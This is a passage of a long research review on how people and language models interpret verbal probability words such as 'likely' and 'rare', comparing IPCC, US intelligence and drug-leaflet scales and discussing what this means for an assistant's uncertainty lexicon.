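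So readers who saw the IPCC's recommended word thought, on average, that most scientists would not agree with the IPCC. Rewording the sentence to use "likely" did not help here, because it still contained a "not". Perceived agreement did rise in another experiment, where the "likely" statement had no negation.

Juanchich and colleagues attribute the effect to how people use such words in conversation. In earlier research, speakers more often called a 30% chance "unlikely" when somebody had just estimated 50%, and "a chance" when the estimate had been 10%. People naturally use "unlikely" to contradict an estimate that seems too high, so readers who see the word in a report may infer that somebody had made such an estimate.

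The effect varied with the subject. In an experiment with newspaper headlines, it was large for rising temperatures in Australia and small for declining rainfall in Africa. In another, the wording made no significant difference to perceived agreement when the forecast exceeded what participants already expected. The results for concern about climate change were also mixed. All the participants in the reported experiments lived in the UK and judged climate forecasts, so the size of the effect in other countries and on other subjects is uncertain.

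Readers also find it harder to translate negative words into numbers. Wintle and colleagues found that interpretations of "unlikely" and "very unlikely" varied more than those of their positive counterparts, and that interpretations of "unlikely" matched the official band worst. This affects the whole lower half of the official scales, where nearly every band has a negative label. The British "realistic possibility" is an exception, since it directs attention to the event.

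Replacing the negative words with positive ones would require new bands. In experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, "a small possibility" meant 15% to 19% on average, which falls in the American band for "very unlikely" (5–20%), not "unlikely" (20–45%). A lexicon may also need both negative and positive wording. Juanchich and colleagues think a negative phrase suits a claim that lacks support, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. An assistant has to answer questions about both baseless rumours and small but real dangers, and a list with only one word for each band would give both the same emphasis.

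### Defining the words as people already use them

Committees drew up the official scales. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, instead tried finding out what people mean by the words, then setting the probability ranges to match.

For climate science, the researchers used answers from about 340 Americans in the international survey, who had given the lowest, highest and best value for each of four words presented without a sentence. They set the boundaries between words in two ways. The simpler was to plot the distribution of people's best values for two neighbouring words and put the boundary where the curves crossed. The other used a membership function, a curve showing how well each probability fits a word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The researchers drew one for each person and word,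 averaged them across people, and assigned each probability to the word that fitted it best.

| Word | IPCC | Band from membership functions |
|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

They then tested the bands on British and Australian participants, who had read the IPCC's sentences with access to its table. Only 27% of the British and 25% of the Australian estimates fell inside the IPCC's bands. The new bands captured 50% and 45%, or 44% and 41% with the simpler method.

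This is a considerable improvement, especially since the participants had access to the IPCC's definitions and had never seen the new ones. But half or more of the estimates still fell outside the band. The measure also favors wide bands, since a word defined as 0% to 100% would score perfectly but convey nothing. The new "very likely" covers 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for the IPCC's, so some of the improvement comes from making the definitions less precise.

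Because the new "likely" starts at 40%, an author could correctly call an event "likely" even though it will probably not happen. The range starts that low because the list has only four words to cover the whole scale and none for an even chance, so "likely" and "unlikely" had to split the middle.

In the second study, 34 Canadian intelligence analysts rated how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, fitted each phrase in a longer list of eight. Ho and colleagues derived bands from these ratings and tested them on 27 British analysts. The membership-function bands captured 79% of the British analysts' readings, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the scale Britain's Defence Intelligence then used. For most phrases, the British analysts' readings were closer to the American scale than to their own country's. Only about 25 people judged each phrase,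 so the percentages are rough.

The Canadian analysts gave "very likely" an average best value of 83% and "almost certainly" 84%. "Remote chance", which the American scale reserves for 1% to 5%, averaged 23%. If people don't distinguish the strongest words, a lexicon based on their usage has no word for 99%, wherever its boundaries are drawn. An assistant often needs one, because a user might check an answer that is 85% likely to be right but not one that is 99% likely. Wintle and colleagues suggest that institutions may have to reserve some words for the extremes by definition. Readers would then have to be taught those definitions.

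Ordinary usage also differs between samples. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 members of the public what the American terms meant to them. The answers matched ICD 203 reasonably well, differing most at the extremes and in the width of the middle category. Ho and colleagues themselves write that no universal lexicon exists, because the best bands depend on the number of terms, the method and the application.

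In 2016, Budescu recommended that the IPCC keep its seven probability words but change their ranges to match ordinary usage, remove the overlaps, and print a range whenever one of the words appears. The IPCC, however, kept its old scale.

### What carries over to an assistant

If an assistant adopted a lexicon and published the table on a web page, its users would be in the same position as the participants who saw only the word. Few would look for the page, since most participants didn't click a link in front of them. On the evidence so far, perhaps six in ten would read the American terms within their bands, and far fewer would do so for the IPCC's terms. An assistant's users could do worse. Wintle and colleagues found that participants who were better with numbers understood the terms better, and their participants, who had signed up to hear about a research project, may be better with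 numbers than most users.

Users might learn the definitions with practice, since some consult an assistant every day. Wintle and colleagues found evidence against quick learning when they asked participants, after the main test, what the words meant to them personally. People who had just seen the official ranges in brackets gave much the same answers as people who had seen none, even though the brackets had helped them understand the test sentences. Nobody in these experiments used a scale for weeks, so slower learning remains possible.

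An assistant can easily print the range beside the word each time, as in "likely (55–80%)". Human analysts have been reluctant to add numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit between 2004 and 2011, in which analysts put a figure such as "1/10" after their probability words. The analysts objected at first, partly because the figures might look like the result of a scientific calculation, but later got used to them.

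Printed ranges would also help across languages. Readers may not attach the same probability to an assistant's "likely" in English as to its nearest equivalent in Turkish or Japanese. Bands derived from American usage, as in Ho and colleagues' climate study, may not fit other languages. In the 2014 study, interpretations differed less between languages when the sentence included the range.

Budescu proposed that authors could give a range narrower than the full band, such as "likely (65–75%)", when their evidence allowed it, and the Illinois volunteers gave narrower ranges themselves when shown narrower ones. An assistant could do this only if its estimate were precise enough, and ten repeated answers are too few to support a range ten points wide.

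Participants in these experiments judged short statements one at a time, whereas an assistant may make thirty claims in a single reply. A bracketed range after every claim would be tiresome to read, and users might start to skip the ranges. Designers could print ranges only for claims users are likely to act on, but these experiments do not show how readers would then interpret the claims without ranges.

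Once the range is printed, the word may add little. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 Canadians and Americans a fictional intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast used NATO's probability scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90%. Each participant saw the word alone, the range alone, or both. Participants' interpretations matched the scale better when they saw the range than when they saw only the word, and adding the word to the range gave no advantage. Mandel and Irwin also cite a 2016 experiment on the side effects of a cancer treatment, in which readers overestimated the risk when they saw a figure such as "up to 1 in 10" and overestimated it far more when the word "common" accompanied the figure.

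## What does a single scale for every subject cost?

The IPCC adopted common terms for uncertainty because each chapter team had described it in its own way in the first two assessments. Mastrandrea, Mach and Ebi (2011) presented the guidance for the fifth assessment as a common language for all the IPCC's working groups, which cover the physics of climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. These groups' members range from glaciologists who run numerical models to social scientists who study policy.

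They don't all use the guidance to the same extent. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts working on the sixth assessment and its special reports in 2018 about how well they knew the rules for evidence ratings, which the IPCC calls "confidence", and how often they followed them.

| Discipline | Familiar with the guidance | Follow it always or very frequently |
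|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 64% | 50% |

Only 16 physical scientists answered, so one person moves their figures by about six percentage points. The comments suggest why other disciplines follow the guidance less. One expert, writing about human choices and values, complained of being "shoehorned into current confidence language guidelines". Another asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Probability words suit events that either happen or don't, so applying one to a school of economics would convey very little. People ask assistants many questions of this kind, such as whether a war was justified or which of two historians has the better account, and an assistant required to attach a probability word to every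 claim would have to invent the probability.

IPCC authors have mostly not used the probability scale for such subjects. In the summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, 6.4% of the uncertainty terms were probability words and 79.4% were confidence ratings. One chapter contained 71% of the probability words in the body of the report, and 42% of the authors with a background in the physical-science working group had worked on it. Confidence ratings made up 93.6% of the terms in the summary of the 2019 report on land, and 98.5% in the summary of the 2019 report on the oceans and ice.

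Those who did use probability words disagreed about what the words meant. The report on the oceans and ice says that Arctic sea ice has "very likely" decreased in every month of the year since 1979. In interviews, most 2019 report authors treated such a phrase as the result of a model or statistical analysis, whose reliability must be judged separately. One treated "very likely" as the authors' overall judgement, equivalent to being very confident. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) likewise argues that neither "statistical frequency" nor "degree of belief" describes all of the IPCC's probabilities.

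Whether researchers report a model's result or their own overall judgment can change which word they should use. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 95% probability, but the researchers see only an 80% chance that the model is sound, and would put the outcome at 50% if it isn't. Their overall probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. They would write "very likely" when reporting the model's result, but only "likely" when giving their overall judgment. An assistant faces the same choice whenever it relays someone else's forecast.

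Authors also found it hard to stop using the defined words in their everyday sense. The land report says that large shifts in land use and crops "will likely be necessary", though apparently no calculation supports "likely". One author was inclined to sum up mixed evidence as "likely" or "unlikely" and had to find substitutes such as "evidence is unconvincing that". If an assistant's developer defined these words, the assistant would have to avoid them whenever it had no probability in mind, including in casual conversation.

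Even the experts often read the terms differently from the official table. Kause and colleagues asked them for the range of probabilities that best represented "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high or medium confidence. When "likely" came with high confidence, 50% of the ranges fell inside the IPCC's band, but with medium confidence only 18% did. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. The IPCC's bands are the same at every level of confidence, but many experts let the quality of the evidence change what the probability word meant. Each expert gave eight ranges, half of them for actual IPCC sentences. Among experts who identified with a single discipline, 29% placed none of the eight inside the official band, compared with 8% of those who identified with several.

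### How the event changes the word

People outside science also use probability words for reasons other than stating a probability. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, contrast two uses of "possibly". In a forecast that it will possibly snow tomorrow, the word conveys a moderate chance. In the remark that someone's bad breath is possibly why people avoid them, it softens an insult, and the speaker is probably quite sure. They cite an analysis of American English in which 39% of probability terms were used for this kind of tact.

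The same word can suggest different probabilities for different diagnoses. Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 people in France to imagine their doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and separately that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common there. On average, people took "possibly" to mean a 59% chance of insomnia and a 67% chance of deafness.

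The difference arose because more participants thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness. Sixty per cent thought the doctor said "possibly" to break the news of deafness gently, but only 17% thought so about insomnia. Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful put the chance of deafness at 74%, while those who thought the doctor was unsure put it at 55%. If only 17% had seen tact in the deafness diagnosis, the average estimate for deafness would have been about 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave nearly identical estimates for the two, 57% and 56%.

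A published definition might help here, because readers could see that the word isn't meant to spare their feelings. But users know that developers train assistants to be considerate, so someone who asks about a lump and reads that it is "possibly" or even "probably" harmless may still wonder how much the assistant softened its answer to be kind.

How common an event is also affects how people interpret the word. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* describes two experiments. In one, professional weather forecasters judged medical situations. In the other, students judged forecasts that differed only in the event's prior probability. The event's usual frequency, or base rate, strongly affected how people read "possible" and stronger words, but affected words such as "rarely" much less. The students' interpretations looked like some kind of average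 of the word's meaning and the base rate.

A simple version of such an average is

*r* = *k* × *m* + (1 − *k*) × *b*,

where *r* is the reader's estimate, *m* the probability the word normally suggests, *b* the base rate and *k* the weight that the reader gives to the word. If "likely" normally suggests 70% and *k* is 0.75, readers will take it to mean 55% for an event with a base rate of 10%, and 72.5% for one with a base rate of 80%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show what can go wrong. A well-informed assistant that calls a rare disease "likely" has already taken its rarity into account. The reader then allows for the rarity a second time and ends up with too low an estimate.

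### Hurricanes and snow flurries

Official scales use the same words for a given probability, however serious the event. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, argued that this could lead readers to underestimate the chance of severe events. They gave each of 152 science students in Boston one of four questionnaires about the weather in early September. Some students played a television forecaster describing a 10% chance in one of the IPCC's terms. Half of these students described a devastating hurricane, and the other half a few snow flurries. The forecasters tended to choose stronger terms for the hurricane, and a few called it "likely" or "very likely".

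The remaining students played viewers who heard that the same events were "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They tended to give the hurricane a lower probability than the snow flurries. The most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries.

In ordinary conversation, speakers exaggerate the chance of a disaster and listeners discount it, so the two habits roughly cancel out. A fixed scale stops the exaggeration but not the discounting, so readers who don't adjust will underestimate the chance of the events where a mistake does the most harm. The students may also have thought hurricanes were rarer than early snow, so severity might not explain the whole difference.

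Severity lowered the estimates for the hurricane but raised them for deafness. Weber and Hilton had found both effects in an earlier experiment, reported in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). They attributed differences in interpretation to base rates and severity, but also found strong effects that neither could explain. As Patt and Schrag describe the experiment, participants judged what a doctor meant by phrases such as "slight chance" for conditions from warts to skin cancer. Once participants knew that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity at first, then fell as the conditions became life-threatening. So a developer couldn't correct for severity just by choosing a weaker or stronger word for serious events.

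Numbers reduce the problem, because readers at least see the correct figure, but they don't remove it. Windschitl and Weber told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. People who believed the destination was Calcutta tended to describe the chance in stronger terms than those who believed it was Honolulu, and later remembered a higher percentage.

### What "common" means on a drug leaflet

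European drug leaflets define frequency words in their own way. A "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of patients, a "rare" one 0.01% to 0.1%, and a "very rare" one fewer than 0.01%. A 6% chance of nausea is therefore "common", although both the IPCC and American intelligence analysts would call a 6% chance "very unlikely".

Pharmacologists need such low bands because a drug may have millions of users. But patients interpret the words much as they would in conversation. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand health risks or prefer to be told about them. The average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%.

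In *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability at 34.2% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%. The first is 180 times the official maximum for "rare". Patients who saw numbers also overestimated the risk of rare effects, but by far less.

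People also choose different words from those the regulators intended. *Risk communication in clinical trials* asked participants to describe given frequencies using the European terms. For a risk of 1 in 200, which is officially "uncommon", 45% chose "common". Only 24% described a risk of 1 in 4,000 as "rare", the official term.

These errors can affect treatment. *Words or numbers?*, a review that pooled several experiments, found that describing side effects in words had a larger effect on whether people would take a drug than describing them in numbers, although the decisions were hypothetical. A lexicon designed for one field can therefore set useful boundaries between its terms and still mislead most of its readers if those terms already have other meanings in everyday speech.

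### The cost of rounding

Even a reader who knows every definition can't distinguish between probabilities in the same band. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss of precision using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. In the tournament, 1,832 volunteers gave numerical probabilities for 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

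The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the band it fell into, as if the forecaster had used a word and the reader had assumed the middle of its range. They compared Brier scores before and after this rounding. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows how much rounding increased this error.

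| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters: mean (median) | Superforecasters: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| the seven bands of ICD 203 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| seven equal bands | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| three equal bands | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| two equal bands | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Superforecasters were the best 2% of participants each year. Their errors were already small, so a small absolute increase could be a large percentage, and a few questions pulled the mean increase far above the median. For forecasters as a whole, using the official American list raised error by less than 1%, an acceptable increase if the words make forecasts easier to use.

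A little algebra shows where the loss comes from. If an event has a true probability *p* and the reader assumes the midpoint *m*, the expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *m*)² + (1 − *p*)*m*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *m*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the error that remains even with a perfect forecast, because the event itself is uncertain. The term (*p* − *m*)² is the error added by rounding. If the forecasts are spread evenly over a band of width *w*, this added error averages *w*²/12. The IPCC's "likely" covers 0.66 to 1.00, or 0.66 to 0.90 if authors use "very likely" whenever it applies. In the narrower band, rounding adds an average of 0.24²/12 = 0.0048, roughly 3% of the unavoidable error, which averages about 0.167. In the full range, it adds 0.0096, twice as much.

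Rounding matters more near the ends of the scale, where the unavoidable error is small. A well-founded forecast of 1% has an unavoidable error of 0.0099. On a scale of seven equal bands, the lowest band has a midpoint of about 7%, and rounding the forecast to that midpoint increases the error by 38%. ICD 203's lowest band runs from 1% to 5%, so its midpoint is 3% and the increase is only 4%. Forecasters often gave extreme values, and 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, which helps to explain why the official list did so much better than the equal bands.

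Precision helps only if the forecasts are accurate enough to justify it. Rounding the superforecasters' most extreme forecasts to seven equal bands increased their error by 85.8% on average. Across all forecasters, the average increase was 3.4%, but the median error fell by 0.5%, probably because rounding made some overconfident forecasts less extreme.

The same applies to an assistant's estimates. An estimate from ten repeated answers has a standard error of 13 points, or an average squared error of about 0.018, while rounding to ICD 203's "likely" adds about 0.005. Narrower bands would do little good for estimates this noisy, but would become worthwhile if the estimates improved.

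Friedman and colleagues also checked whether some subjects called for more precision than others. For each question, they looked for the smallest number of equal bands that did not make the typical forecast detectably worse. That number was more than seven for 42% of the questions, but a question's region and topic did little to predict whether it was one of them. This counts against designing a separate scale for each topic within world politics. However, all the questions were about world politics, and they closed an average of 76 days after the forecast. Because the volunteers gave numbers and the researchers did the rounding, the results also don't show how well people would forecast if they thought in words.

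### When one chance in a hundred is a lot

The IPCC's scale is as coarse at the bottom as at the top, since "exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a million chance. The difference has little effect on Brier scores. A reader who assigns the midpoint, 0.5%, to an event with a 1 in a million chance adds only 0.000025 to the expected squared error.

The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to take precautions. Suppose a fault could destroy a $500,000 house, and a $250 part would prevent it. On average, the part pays for itself if the chance of the fault is above 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $5,000, and the owner should buy the part. At 1 in a million, the expected loss is 50 cents. An owner who knows only that the fault is "exceptionally unlikely" can't tell which case applies, because the term correctly describes both, even though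 their expected losses differ by a factor of 10,000.

The American scale doesn't solve this problem, because its lowest band goes no lower than 1%, which leaves no word for a chance of 1 in a million. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from using numbers were especially large for very rare events.

Patt and Schrag defend broad terms. Climate scientists often disagree widely about the chance of an extreme event, such as the rapid collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, and may never settle on a number. Large assessments that depended on consensus had been less likely than smaller ones to provide information about such a collapse. A broad term lets a committee mention the danger without agreeing on a figure, which Patt and Schrag consider better than leaving it out.

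An assistant can give a very small probability without a committee's agreement, but it needs a reliable source for the number. Asking itself the same question ten times won't provide one. If 1% of its answers would differ from the rest, all ten will still agree 90% of the time, so ten identical answers don't distinguish a 1% chance of error from one in a million. Drug trials, accident statistics and engineering tests sometimes provide such numbers, and replacing "1 in 50,000" with "exceptionally unlikely" then discards the most useful part of the answer.

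### A lexicon for each field

Each field could have its own list, with bands suited to its decisions. This has partly happened already. EFSA adapted the IPCC scale for food safety, and four of the five bands on drug leaflets lie at or below 10%, where most decisions about side effects arise. Kause and colleagues suggest studying whether the IPCC's guidance would benefit from additional language for particular disciplines, including the social sciences and engineering.

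Separate lexicons work best when writer and reader both know which one applies. A patient reading a drug leaflet knows that the lexicon for drugs applies. A general-purpose assistant would first have to classify the question, and many questions don't belong to one field. Estimating the chance that a heatwave will cause deaths in a care home involves weather, medicine and the building's cooling system. The developer would need a rule for such cases, and the user would need to know it.

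A single conversation can also move between fields. Someone planning a trip might ask about the side effects of malaria tablets and the risk of a rail strike. With a lexicon for each field, the assistant could correctly call nausea "common" and a strike "very unlikely" when both have a probability of 6%. The traveller would prepare for the nausea and ignore the strike. A single lexicon would at least let the traveller compare the two risks.

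The assistant could name the scale each time, as in "common, on the scale used for drug leaflets". But that takes more words than "about 6%", and the reader would still have to look up the range that "common" covers.

Developers of specialised products, such as a tool that drafts intelligence reports, can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing one scale in advance. But their users may still ask about other subjects. An analyst who asks the tool about the side effects of a travel vaccine would get an answer in intelligence terms, while the clinic's leaflet uses medical ones.

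## Do models use probability words correctly when the probability is known?

The largest models in recent tests use probability words roughly as people do in everyday English, but many small models don't. It is less clear whether any of them can follow an official table that defines each word by a probability range, because most experimenters gave the models the words without the ranges.

In these experiments, researchers give a model a probability word and ask for a number, or give it a number and ask for a word, so the model doesn't have to estimate how probable a claim is. An assistant needs both skills because it turns numbers into words when it writes an answer and interprets other people's words when it summarises a report.

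### What models take the words to mean

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 123 people who had put numbers on 17 probability phrases. The researchers placed each phrase in 15 short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and asked each model how probable the event was. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 of the phrases, and GPT-4's for 12. *npj Complexity* published the study in 2026. *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (Ballon), a news article from the researchers' institute, puts the number of phrases in that version at 13.

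GPT-4's answers matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but not for many other words. Its median answer differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance when a human reader assumes about 65%.

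The wording of the question may explain part of this gap. The researchers asked the model for its own estimate of the event's probability, so the answer could depend on background information about the event as well as on the phrase. Several of the sentences described things that are usually true, such as a museum getting crowded at weekends. The survey respondents had judged the phrases without these sentences.

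Switching the prompts from English to Chinese moved GPT-4's median for "highly likely" by 10 points and for "we doubt" by 40. Translation could explain the larger change, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which implies that something is true. ERNIE-4.0, which the Chinese company Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed from the survey respondents by 40 points on "we doubt". A developer who wanted one lexicon in several languages would have to test every word in each language.

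The evidence that pronouns matter is weaker. Kejriwal writes that estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she". The 2024 version of the study found no significant difference between the two pronouns, and Ballon attributes the rigidity to the use of either one. But the sentences with pronouns also differed in topic. They described personal habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral sentences were about concerts, restaurants and airfields.

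### Reading somebody else's "probably"

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested how 94 people and ten models interpret 14 expressions of uncertainty. They attributed each statement to a speaker, for example Maria, who believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Nobody can know whether an unnamed boss has two pets, so the only useful information is the word "likely". This separates the effect of the word from the model's own opinion of the statement.

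Each answer's score was the share of people who had given the same number for that expression, in steps of five points. Always giving the most popular number would have scored 27.6%. An average person scored 17.6%, GPT-4 scored 24.4% and Google's Gemini scored 25.4%. Seven of the ten models came closer to the popular answers than individual people typically did. The models' answers also varied less than people's, so the models captured the typical reading of a word better than the range of readings.

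The results changed when the speaker's statement was about general knowledge. In the six best models, the average estimate was 7 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true, even though the speaker used the same words. For "possible", the difference was almost 50 points. People's answers shifted far less. In another test with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models showed the same bias, with differences of 6 to 17 points.

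Belief also affected the models' writing. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two short texts with the same structure. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activities were the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" it. In the other, scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination increased the chance of autism, and ChatGPT wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline understated how sure the scientists were in the text, though the weaker wording may have been better for public health.

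An assistant that summarises an intelligence report could change the analysts' judgements in this way without anyone noticing. Requiring it to copy defined probability words exactly would prevent this, since it would not have to interpret them. This would only help with sources that use defined words.

The bias persisted at a higher sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable next word. Belem and colleagues used a temperature of 0 in their main tests. When they repeated the test on three OpenAI models at a temperature of 1, the gap between true and false statements was still 11 to 28 points.

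### When an official definition exists

When models aren't given a table of definitions, they follow everyday usage rather than official definitions. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots in March 2025 what ten probability terms meant in medical questions. They compared the answers with their earlier review of how people read the terms. In the table, the official ranges in the first two rows are the European ones for drug leaflets, and those in the other rows are from the IPCC and ICD 203.

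| Term | People's average | Chatbots' average (lowest to highest) | Official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare | 10.0% | 4.2% (1.6–6.0%) | 0.01–0.1% |
| common | 58.7% | 36.2% (16.5–65.5%) | 1–10% |
| unlikely | 17.7% | 19.2% (18.0–20.5%) | IPCC 0–33%; ICD 203 20–45% |
| likely | 71.9% | 69.1% (66.8–74.2%) | IPCC 66–100%; ICD 203 55–80% |
| very likely | 84.3% | 82.2% (77.0–90.0%) | IPCC 90–100%; ICD 203 80–95% |

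The chatbots agreed closely with one another about "likely" and took it to mean slightly less than people did, so the gap that Kejriwal describes doesn't appear in every test. Three of the four put "very likely" below 90%, where the IPCC's range begins. The four disagreed widely about "common", and even the lowest average, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was above the official maximum of 10%. A patient who asked one of these chatbots to explain a leaflet could greatly overestimate a risk, unless the chatbot looked up the definition.

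Jackson and colleagues obtained these figures by instructing the chatbots to give a number. When they asked the questions as a patient might, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave no number about 93% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none 31% of the time. Chatbots gave one even less often when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe. These changes also shifted the numbers significantly in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term. An assistant with a lexicon should give frightened and calm users the same answer to "what do you mean by 'unlikely'?"

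### Nineteen models and eleven expressions

In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues published a broader test of newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They presented eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", without a surrounding sentence, and asked each model ten times for a probability from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with a 1990 summary by the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, which pooled 20 studies of how people interpret such words.

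On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. Their figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly matched the human ones. For other expressions, their figures tended to be too high, whether the wording was positive or negative.

A measure that Petridis and colleagues calculated for pairs of opposites gives an idea of the size of this shift. If a word *w* has the average reading μ(*w*) and its opposite *w′* has the average reading μ(*w′*), the measure is

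*D* = μ(*w*) + μ(*w′*) − 100.

For "likely" and "unlikely", *D* was −15 for people and −4.3 for models, so people's two readings added up to 85 and the models' to 95.7. The models' total was 10.7 points higher, an average of a little over 5 points per word. The same calculation gives about 3.6 points for "probable" and "improbable", and 1.4 for "very likely" and "very unlikely".

Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may assume a lower chance than the model means. The direction of this error is useful to know, but the 5-point gap is small compared with the differences between readers. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 21 points. The gap also seemed about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference was inconclusive. Because the benchmark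 dates from 1990, some of the gap could reflect changes in how people use the words.

"Possible" was by far the most problematic word. The models' average was about 51, compared with 37 for people, and they disagreed with one another more about it than about any other word. People also disagreed in the older studies, where some respondents put it close to zero and others close to 50, perhaps because "possible" can mean either "not ruled out" or "quite plausible". For this word, Belem and colleagues also found a gap of almost 50 points between true and false statements. Kent kept the bare word out of his chart, and these results support leaving it out of an assistant's lexicon.

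Petridis and colleagues then repeated the test but asked for a short explanation with each number. Most models' answers became more stable, but they remained too high. Explaining also caused some models to make mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.4, sometimes rated "impossible" at 50%, and once at 90%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, estimated how likely somebody was to type the prompt instead of answering it.

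### From number to word and back

A model can assign a sensible number to every probability word and still choose words badly. Petridis and colleagues tested both directions by having models turn random numbers into phrases, then turn those phrases back into numbers. The round-trip error is the difference between the first and last numbers. If a model turns 72 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, the error is 3. They ran 150 round trips with each model, using 26 different numbers.

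A good result has to beat a simple trick. A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, because random numbers between 0 and 100 lie that far from the middle on average. At the other extreme, even a perfectly consistent model makes some error if it has only a few phrases. Suppose it divides the scale into *v* equal bands and always returns the middle of the band. Each band is 100/*v* points wide, and a random number inside it lies a quarter of that width from the middle on average. The smallest possible average error is then

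(1/4) × (100/*v*) = 25/*v*.

With ten phrases, the minimum is 2.5 points. Petridis and colleagues calculated this minimum for each model from the number of different values in its final answers. They also counted how many different phrases each model used when given the same number several times.

| Model | Round-trip error | Smallest possible error | Different phrases in five attempts (approximate) |
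|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 26.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The last four models did worse than a model that always answered 50, but not all of them answered at random. Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's answers thousands of times to see what chance would produce, and only Mistral 7B was clearly indistinguishable from chance, with Llama 3 8B a borderline case. GPT-5.4 nano chose its phrases fairly consistently, and its errors came mainly from turning those phrases back into numbers.

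ICD 203 provides a useful comparison for the best models. Suppose an analyst applies it perfectly, and the reader knows the table and always assumes the middle of the band. If the lowest and highest bands extend to 0 and 100, the seven bands are 5, 15, 25, 10, 25, 15 and 5 points wide. A band of width *w* contains a share *w*/100 of the numbers, which lie *w*/4 from its middle on average. The average error is therefore

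(5² + 15² + 25² + 10² + 25² + 15² + 5²) / 400 ≈ 4.6 points.

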